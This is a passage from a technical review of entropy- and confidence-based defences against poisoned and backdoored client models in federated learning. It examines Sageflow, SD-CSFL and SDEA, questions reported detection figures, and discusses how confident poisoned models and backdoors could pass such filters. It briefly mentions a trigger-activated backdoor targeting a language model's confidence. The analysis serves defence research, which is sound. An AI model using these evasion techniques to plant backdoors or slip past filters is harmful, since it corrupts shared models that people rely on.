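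Unlike SDEA, the method needs no public data, but the operator has to choose $s$, and the server relies on losses that the clients report, which a malicious client can falsify. The method therefore also uses the clients' gradients, and tends to favour clients whose gradients agree with the combined update. Each training step takes two exchanges between server and clients, although Parsa and colleagues report that faster learning makes up for some or all of the added communication.

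### Generated test images

Alharbi and colleagues return to testing each client's model separately, as Sageflow does, but use generated images. ChatGPT-3.5 helps write descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turns them into pictures. The server had 14,523 of these images for CIFAR-10. For Birds, a dataset with 525 species, it had 20,475, an average of 39 per species.

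The pictures are artistic, with exaggerated effects and bold brushstrokes. Alharbi and colleagues chose this style because they expect honest models to have stable entropy on such images and poisoned models to have higher and more erratic entropy. In their tests, using generated images instead of real CIFAR-10 images slightly reduced accuracy.

The server draws from the pictures so that each class appears about equally often. This improved accuracy and reduced the success of two backdoor attacks when client data was non-IID, but made no significant difference when the data was evenly distributed.

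The descriptions also serve as labels, so a server could compute each model's loss and add Sageflow's loss weighting, but SD-CSFL uses only the entropy. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the method, lists the quality of the generated images as the first limitation. A general image generator is good enough for common animals and birds, but it may be much worse at drawing something like a rare kind of tumour.

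Other researchers generate test data on the server too. Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025) check client updates against the output of a conditional GAN, so they don't need an external dataset. A conditional GAN is a generator that can produce examples of a requested class. *Robust Federated Learning with Confidence-Weighted Filtering and GAN-Based Completion* (2025) instead combines confidence and generated data to deal with noisy labels and missing classes in clients' datasets.

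### Rejecting both ends of the ranking

SD-CSFL's server averages each model's entropy over the generated images and ranks the clients by this average. The operator chooses a number $\delta$, and the server rejects every client whose average entropy is below the $\delta/2$ quantile or above the $1-\delta/2$ quantile. Alharbi and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.60 in all their main tests, so the server kept the clients between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

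A relative rule has two advantages over a threshold in nats. It needs no adjustment for the number of classes, even though maximum entropy rises from 2.30 nats for CIFAR-10 to 6.26 for Birds. It can also catch attackers whose entropy is high only compared with that of other clients. The plot of scores under the A Little Is Enough attack ends at 0.7 nats, so every client in it would have passed Sageflow's threshold of 1. The attackers stood out because the honest clients' entropy was even lower. Alharbi and colleagues attribute the detection to the attack driving entropy towards the maximum, but the entropies in their plot are far below it.

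By rejecting low scores, SD-CSFL closes a gap in Sageflow's filter, which would probably accept an enlarged model such as −10$w$. But it also rejects honest clients whose models are unusually confident. A client with two easily distinguished classes, the kind Sageflow is least likely to reject, could be among the first that SD-CSFL rejects.

A rejected client also doesn't receive the next global model. It continues training its own copy and can return if a later score falls within the band. Withholding the global model makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but it may harm honest clients. A model that keeps training on one client's data tends to become more confident, which could push its score further below the lower limit. If the client returns, its model no longer shares a starting point with the others, so averaging may work less well. Alharbi and colleagues offer the alternative of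 sending rejected clients the global model with a tiny amount of noise. This should avoid both problems, though it made performance fluctuate slightly in their tests.

### The rule applied to thirty clients

Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients and report that, when 12 were malicious, the 30–70 band caught all 12 and wrongly rejected 17% of the honest clients. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rule.

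The band's limits depend only on rank, so the server rejects the same number of models in every round, even if there are no attackers. With 30 different scores and the usual way of computing percentiles, it rejects the nine lowest and the nine highest and keeps the other 12.

If the 12 attackers all have the highest scores, the server rejects nine of them and keeps three, but it also rejects the nine most confident honest clients. It therefore catches 75% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 50% of the honest clients. The attackers' share falls only from 40% of all clients to 25% of those that remain.

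The rule can catch all 12 if at least three have unusually low scores. But it must still reject 18 clients, so at least six would be honest, which is 33% and not 17%. The other settings in the same table do not match either:

| Percentiles kept | Rejections under the rule | Attackers caught, as reported | Honest clients rejected, as reported | Total rejections implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5–87.5 | 8 | 75%, or 9 | 8%, or 1.4 | 10.4 |
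| 30–70 | 18 | 100%, or 12 | 17%, or 3.1 | 15.1 |
| 37.5–62.5 | 22 | 100%, or 12 | 27%, or 4.9 | 16.9 |

The widest band rejects too few clients to match the reported results, and the two narrower bands reject too many. Averaging over several rounds would not explain the mismatch, because each band rejects the same number of clients in every round. The score plots appear to show 15 clients instead of 30, but the 30–70 band would reject ten of those 15, an even larger share.

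The reported F1 score of 0.89 is consistent with rejecting 12 attackers and three honest clients, so a simple misprint is unlikely. Alharbi gives the same rule and table in the thesis, and the paper's appendix does not explain the difference. The code may compute the limits differently. Until that is clear, the detection rates are not evidence for the rule as published.

The same doubt applies to the paper's comparison of percentiles with a band of half a standard deviation on either side of the median score. The band caught 93% of attackers and wrongly rejected 6% of honest clients, for an F1 score of 0.85, and Alharbi and colleagues conclude that percentiles work better. With a more uneven class split, the band caught only 67% of attackers, compared with a reported 100% for percentiles.

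The standard-deviation rule can at least produce such figures, because its number of rejections varies. Suppose 18 honest clients score around 0.3 nats and 12 attackers around 1.5. The median is close to 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so the band runs from roughly 0 to 0.6 and separates the two groups. The attackers' distant scores widen the band. Without attackers it shrinks, and if the honest scores follow a bell curve, about 62% of them fall outside it.

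Keeping the middle of the ranking works worst when most clients are malicious. If 18 of the 30 clients are malicious and all have the highest scores, the server keeps nine attackers and three honest clients, so the attackers' share rises from 60% to 75%. A fixed threshold between the two groups' scores would reject all 18 attackers.

Alharbi and colleagues nevertheless report some protection at that ratio. They tested an adaptive backdoor called A3FL on CIFAR-10 with the more uneven split. With 20% attackers, accuracy was around 60% and the backdoor succeeded less than 20% of the time. With 60% attackers, accuracy stayed above 40% and the backdoor's success rate peaked at around 60%.

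### A guarantee that assumes honest scores

Alharbi and colleagues call $\delta$ a false-positive budget and state that the chance of rejecting an honest client is at most $\delta$ in each round. They base this bound on conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting limits that hold for any distribution of the scores.

Conformal prediction starts from a set of scores known to be normal. If a new score comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has about a 60% chance of landing in the outermost 60% of places. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the new score and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities.

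SD-CSFL has no set of scores known to be honest. It computes the limits from all the clients, including the attackers, who can therefore move the limits. The rule always rejects a share $\delta$ of the clients, give or take rounding. If a share $r$ is malicious and no attacker is among those rejected, the share of honest clients rejected is

$$\frac{\delta}{1-r}$$

With $\delta = 0.25$ and $r = 0.4$, that is 42% instead of the promised 25%, and with $\delta = 0.60$ it is 100%. In the 30-client example, 12 attackers whose scores fall in the middle of the ranking would fill all 12 places in the band, and the server would build the global model from their models alone.

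For such an attack, the attackers must estimate the middle of the honest scores. They could try this by training a few models honestly and measuring the models' entropy on similar images. Alharbi assumes that attackers act independently and do not know the honest clients' updates. This assumption makes the extreme case less likely but does not restore the guarantee.

The guarantee is also weak where it holds. A limit of 60% allows the server to reject most honest clients in every round, and it applies only to the average across honest clients. With non-IID data, clients are not exchangeable, so a client with ambiguous images may exceed the upper entropy limit every time while others never do.

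A server could get closer to a guarantee by ranking each client against models that it has trained honestly itself, using simulated clients like those of Bendoukha and colleagues. Attackers could then no longer move the limits, and the server would not have to reject a fixed share of clients when nobody is attacking. But the server would need training data from the clients' task to simulate them, and SD-CSFL was designed to avoid needing such data.

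## Can a poisoned model pass as a confident honest one?

A poisoned model can pass as a confident honest one because prediction entropy depends on the gaps between a model's class scores, which can be large whether the model is right or wrong. Sageflow's loss weighting limits the influence of many confident poisoned models, but it is unreliable when honest clients also have high losses, and it cannot work without labels. Backdoors are the hardest case because a backdoored model can be accurate on every image the server tests. Researchers disagree about whether planting a backdoor changes entropy.

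### The same decisions with more confidence

Suppose a model with three classes gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0, while another model gives it scores five times as large. Both choose the same class, but their entropies are very different:

| | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 10, 5, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Loss if the top class is correct | 0.41 | 0.007 |
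| Loss if the second class is correct | 1.41 | 5.01 |
| Loss if the third class is correct | 2.41 | 10.01 |

If the models differ in this way on every image, they have the same accuracy, but a threshold of 0.5 rejects one and accepts the other. Similarly, a confident poisoned model can make all the same mistakes as an uncertain one.

The larger scores also change the loss, but not always in the direction a defender would want. They reduce it on correct answers and increase it on mistakes. If the second class was correct every time the model in this example made a mistake, the two effects balance at an accuracy of about 90%. Above that, the more confident model has both lower entropy and lower loss.

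### One class for every image

A model that assigns all probability to "shirt" for every image has an entropy of zero. Park and colleagues concede that entropy cannot help when an attacker biases a model towards particular classes, and they rely on loss weighting then.

Loss weighting works well against the extreme version. On public data with ten equally common classes, nine-tenths of the images are not shirts, and the model gives their true classes a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. A less extreme version is harder to catch. If the model gives "shirt" a probability of 0.8 and splits the rest evenly, its entropy is 0.94 nats, which is low enough to pass a threshold of 1. Its loss is 3.45, lower than the 5.4 that an honest client can have when it has forgotten all but its own two classes.

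The weight that such a model receives therefore depends on how much the honest clients have forgotten. Suppose a fifth of the clients send it, all clients have equal amounts of data, and all honest clients have the same loss:

| Honest clients' loss | Attackers' combined weight, $\delta = 1$ | Attackers' combined weight, $\delta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7% | 0.05% |
| 3.45 | 20% | 20% |
| 5.44 | 28% | 71% |

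Raising $\delta$ strengthens the defence in the top row and helps the attackers in the bottom row. Park and colleagues' label-flipping run was closer to the top row, because honest clients had clearly lower losses than the attackers. But an operator who chooses a high $\delta$ is relying on that difference in losses.

### Manipulating confidence without losing accuracy

Several studies have deliberately changed a network's confidence while leaving its accuracy intact. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows that tiny changes to ImageNet photographs can lower a network's confidence in its correct answers and raise its confidence in its mistakes, without changing any predicted class. After one such change, a network was more confident when it mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank than when it correctly identified an actual tank. With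 the strongest changes tested on EfficientNet, about 20% of the network's most confident predictions were wrong.

This attack does not transfer directly to federated learning, because the server chooses the test images and the client only supplies the model. It also would not necessarily lower average entropy, because it makes correct predictions less confident, and most of an accurate network's predictions are correct. But it does show that confidence can stop indicating whether a prediction is correct while accuracy stays the same.

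Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, changed the model itself to study how a dishonest company could misuse uncertainty. A lender, for example, could make its model unsure about certain applicants as an excuse to turn them away. In one test, they trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad groups, then retrained it to be unsure about willow trees. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.98% to 83.92%, and accuracy on willows stayed at about 92%, but the calibration error rose from 0.066 to 0.182.

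Rabanser and colleagues' retraining lowered confidence, whereas an attacker facing Sageflow would want it high. But they also proved that for any feed-forward network and any box-shaped region of its inputs, there is another network that adds a chosen non-negative amount to each class score inside the region and behaves identically outside it. Adding only to the leading class's score increases confidence without changing the decision. The proof shows that such a network exists, but they describe the construction as cumbersome in practice.

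Language models are vulnerable too. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that targets a language model's confidence and has no effect until a trigger appears in the input.

Rabanser and colleagues detect their own manipulation by measuring calibration on labelled reference data. A Sageflow server also has labelled data and could run the same test, but many honest clients would fail it. A client that is 99% sure of one of its two classes on every image is right on at most 20% of a balanced ten-class dataset. Its calibration error is about 0.79, over four times that of the manipulated willow model.

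### Confidence that the client reports

Li, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Malicious Attacks in Federated Learning via Confidence-aware Defense*, make a stronger assumption than Park and colleagues do. They argue that every kind of attack pushes a model away from its previous state and so makes it less certain. Their server sorts clients into two clusters by confidence, discards the less confident cluster and gives extra weight to the most confident of the remaining clients. They report better accuracy than existing defences when 25%, 50% and 75% of clients are malicious.

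The confidence score in this method is calculated from loss. For an example with loss $L$ in a task with $C$ classes, it is

$$\sigma = \exp\!\left(-W\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\max\!\left(-\tfrac{2}{e},\; \tfrac{L-\ln C}{\lambda}\right)\right)\right)$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, the inverse of $xe^x$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The score is 1 when the loss equals that of a uniform guess, and rises to at most 2.72 as the loss falls. Each client calculates its average score on its own training data and sends it to the server with the model.

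A client with consistently flipped labels can fit them as well as an honest client fits true ones, so its score is just as high. Randomly shuffled labels, which Li and colleagues give as an example of data poisoning, are much harder to fit and should produce a low score. A malicious client can also report a false score.

Cryptography could prevent false reports. Rabanser and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove, without revealing its model, that its confidence scores came from that model. For a 50-layer image network, the proof took 333 seconds per image, or about 55 hours for 600 images. The proof would also have to use the server's images, since a correctly computed score on falsely labelled data would still be misleading.

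### Entropy and loss together

A defender of Sageflow can reply that it checks each model's loss as well as its entropy on the public data, which limits an attacker who wants to reduce accuracy in general. If the attacker's model makes uncertain predictions, the entropy threshold removes it. If its predictions are confident and mostly wrong, its loss is high and it gets little weight. If they are confident and mostly right, the model can do only limited harm on similar inputs.

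When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A model with average loss $L$ therefore misclassifies at most a fraction $L/0.693$ of the images. A loss of 0.1 guarantees an accuracy of at least about 86%, but the guarantee disappears once the loss reaches 0.693.

This bound does not involve entropy. The server cannot require a low loss, because honest clients with few classes also often have models that are confident and mostly wrong on the public data. It therefore gives similar treatment to an attacker whose model behaves the same way. If the server could require a low loss, it would exclude uncertain models as well as wrong ones and would not need the threshold.

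Loss weighting is also soft, so a poisoned model with a high loss keeps some weight and can contribute again in the next round. A strict cut-off would stop this but would also exclude many honest clients.

The argument also holds only if a model that works well alone also works well in an average. Sageflow's server tests each model separately and then averages their parameters. Two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, and so have the same entropy and loss. But averaging two working networks can produce a bad one, as McMahan and colleagues found. A malicious model could therefore pass both checks and still damage the global model. SDEA is better able to detect this because it tests the mixture. Limiting the size of updates would also help, though neither paper tested this case.

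### Without labels, or with narrow public data

Without labels, the server cannot use loss weighting. SDEA's diversity term can still detect a model that always predicts the same class, but not one that consistently swaps classes. To detect a swap, the server could compare each client's predictions with those of the current global model. That would help only if the global model were already fairly accurate, and the predictions of honest clients with unusual data would also differ from the global model's.

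Even a check against labelled data can miss a serious problem if it affects few images. Suppose a model is correct everywhere except on one rare type of image, which makes up 1% of the public data, and there it gives a wrong class a probability of 0.99. Those mistakes add only about 0.07 to its average loss and do not change its entropy. Both scores are averages over all images, so a model can score well and still be wrong about every patient with a particular disease.

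If the public data do not contain the affected images, neither score detects the manipulation. Rabanser and colleagues tested this for their calibration check by gradually removing examples of the manipulated region from the reference data, and detection became less reliable on every dataset. With Sageflow, public scans from one hospital would not show how a client's model behaves on scans from another hospital's equipment. Adding more images from the same hospital would make the averages more precise but would not fix this.

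### Do backdoors raise entropy?

A backdoor exploits this gap, since the server does not know the trigger and its images do not contain it. Huang and colleagues did not test any backdoors, but they list as a limitation of SDEA that a backdoored model could be as confident as an honest one. Sageflow's results also suggest this, since it only slowed the unscaled attack.

Alharbi and colleagues argue that backdoor training leaves a model less certain about ordinary images because the attacker has two conflicting goals. The model must classify ordinary images correctly and assign images with the trigger to a chosen class. In their plots, attackers have higher entropy than honest clients under three backdoor attacks, A3FL, F3BA and CerP. The axes of these plots reach 1.6 to 1.75 nats.

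The goals need not conflict, though. If the network can recognise the trigger, it can learn one answer for images that have it and another for those that do not. Each ordinary image then has one consistent label, and cross-entropy training pushes the entropy of its prediction towards zero. The conflict is greatest when the network cannot recognise the trigger, because images it cannot tell apart then have different labels. As with labels flipped to one wrong class, the best-fitting prediction for those images has an entropy of 0.69 nats when half the examples are poisoned, 0.33 when a tenth are and 0.06 when a hundredth are. Alharbi and colleagues' attackers poisoned half their data, so the conflict should have been unusually strong. A3FL also adapts its trigger during training, which may keep the conflict from disappearing. But 0.69 is well below the top of the plots, so other causes probably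 contributed to any scores near the top.

One possible cause is that Alharbi and colleagues used stylised test pictures, and a model may be uncertain on these even if it is confident on photographs. Another is that SD-CSFL leaves a flagged attacker to train alone on partly poisoned data, so the attacker's later entropy may reflect this isolation as well as the backdoor.

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* takes a third position, that backdoored models are abnormally confident on random inputs. Its method shows each model several kinds of meaningless input, such as random words or one word repeated, and computes

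$$\max_x \; P_{\max}(x)\left(1 - \frac{H(x)}{\ln Q}\right)$$

where $P_{\max}(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class. The score is 0 for a uniform prediction and about 0.96 for a ten-class prediction with 0.99 on one class. A single confident answer is enough to produce a high score.

The method assumes that an honest model's predictions on random inputs are close to uniform. The paper's argument is that each class score averages about zero over random inputs. But scores can average zero and still vary widely between inputs, and Hein and colleagues' networks were highly confident on scaled-up noise. *Beyond Passive Aggregation* partly allows for this by comparing each model's score with the median of the others. This comparison works if honest models respond to the inputs in similar ways.

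These claims may be compatible. A backdoored model could be more uncertain than an honest one on stylised pictures, equally confident on ordinary photographs and more confident on noise. Whether its uncertainty is higher or lower on triggered images than on clean ones can also depend on the attack. *PSBD* (2024) randomly switched off parts of a CIFAR-10 network and measured uncertainty by how much its predictions varied. Under most attacks, the predictions varied less on the poisoned training images than on the clean ones, but under an attack called Adaptive-Blend they varied slightly more. A server would need the poisoned images to make this comparison.

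A controlled experiment could settle the disagreement. Researchers would train pairs of models from the same global model and the same client's data, with a backdoor in only one of each pair. They would give both versions of the client the new global model each round and vary the poisoned share from about 1% to 50%. They would measure entropy on photographs from the client's own source, unrelated photographs and stylised pictures, and check that the backdoor worked in each case. If working backdoors raised entropy even on ordinary photographs and with a small poisoned share, Alharbi and colleagues' explanation would hold in general. If the difference appeared only with heavy poisoning, stylised pictures or isolated clients, it would be a product of their setup. To be useful for filtering, the increase would also have to be detectable despite the differences among honest clients, which were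 large in Huang and colleagues' measurements.

### How each rule treats an overconfident model

The rules differ most in how they treat unusually low entropy:

| Rule | Names one class for every image | Confident, but with the classes exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold alone | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Threshold with loss weighting | Reduces its weight if honest losses are lower | Reduces its weight if honest losses are lower |
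| Li and colleagues' clustering | Can favour it if it fits the client's own labels | Can favour it if it fits the client's own labels |
| SDEA's learned weights | Entropy favours it, diversity counts against it | Probably depends on how many clients share the exchange |
| SD-CSFL's two-sided band | Rejects it if its entropy is in the lowest 30% | Rejects it if its entropy is in the lowest 30% |

Under a fixed threshold, a model gains nothing from being more confident than it needs to be to pass. SDEA can give a more confident model more weight, because doing so lowers the entropy of the mixture. Its equal-shares step might not correct this. Suppose two overconfident attackers have learned weights of 0.25 each and eight honest clients have 0.0625 each. The server would treat the two attackers as the honest group and leave them with half the total weight. In the cases Huang and colleagues measured,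 the attackers' models were uncertain, so it is not known whether overconfidence would shift the weights that far.

SD-CSFL's band is the only one of these rules that rejects models for low entropy, so it also rejects confident honest clients. It does not catch a poisoned model of average confidence. One example is inner-product manipulation, an attack that turns the combined update against the direction of honest training but barely changes the predicted probabilities. Alharbi and colleagues acknowledge that these attackers' scores often fall inside the band.

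### Attackers who aim at the score

PoiSAFL, an attack by Pang and colleagues that anticipates the server's defences, comes closest to testing the entropy filter directly. They report that it defeats Sageflow's filter. The papers that introduced Sageflow, SDEA and SD-CSFL include no tests of an attacker that optimises its model against the entropy score. Alharbi and colleagues chose attacks known for evading defences, but none was designed to evade SD-CSFL's entropy band. In the text-classification experiment in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, the attacker disguises the distance and direction of its update.

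That paper considers an attacker that trains its model to be uncertain on random inputs. It proposes keeping the test inputs secret, so that the attacker would have to suppress confidence on all kinds of noise. It also proposes a second test, which measures how much predictions change when the server slightly disturbs the network's internal signals.

Keeping the server's images secret would help Sageflow less. Its scores are averages over hundreds of ordinary images, so a client with similar images can estimate the scores without knowing which images the server uses.
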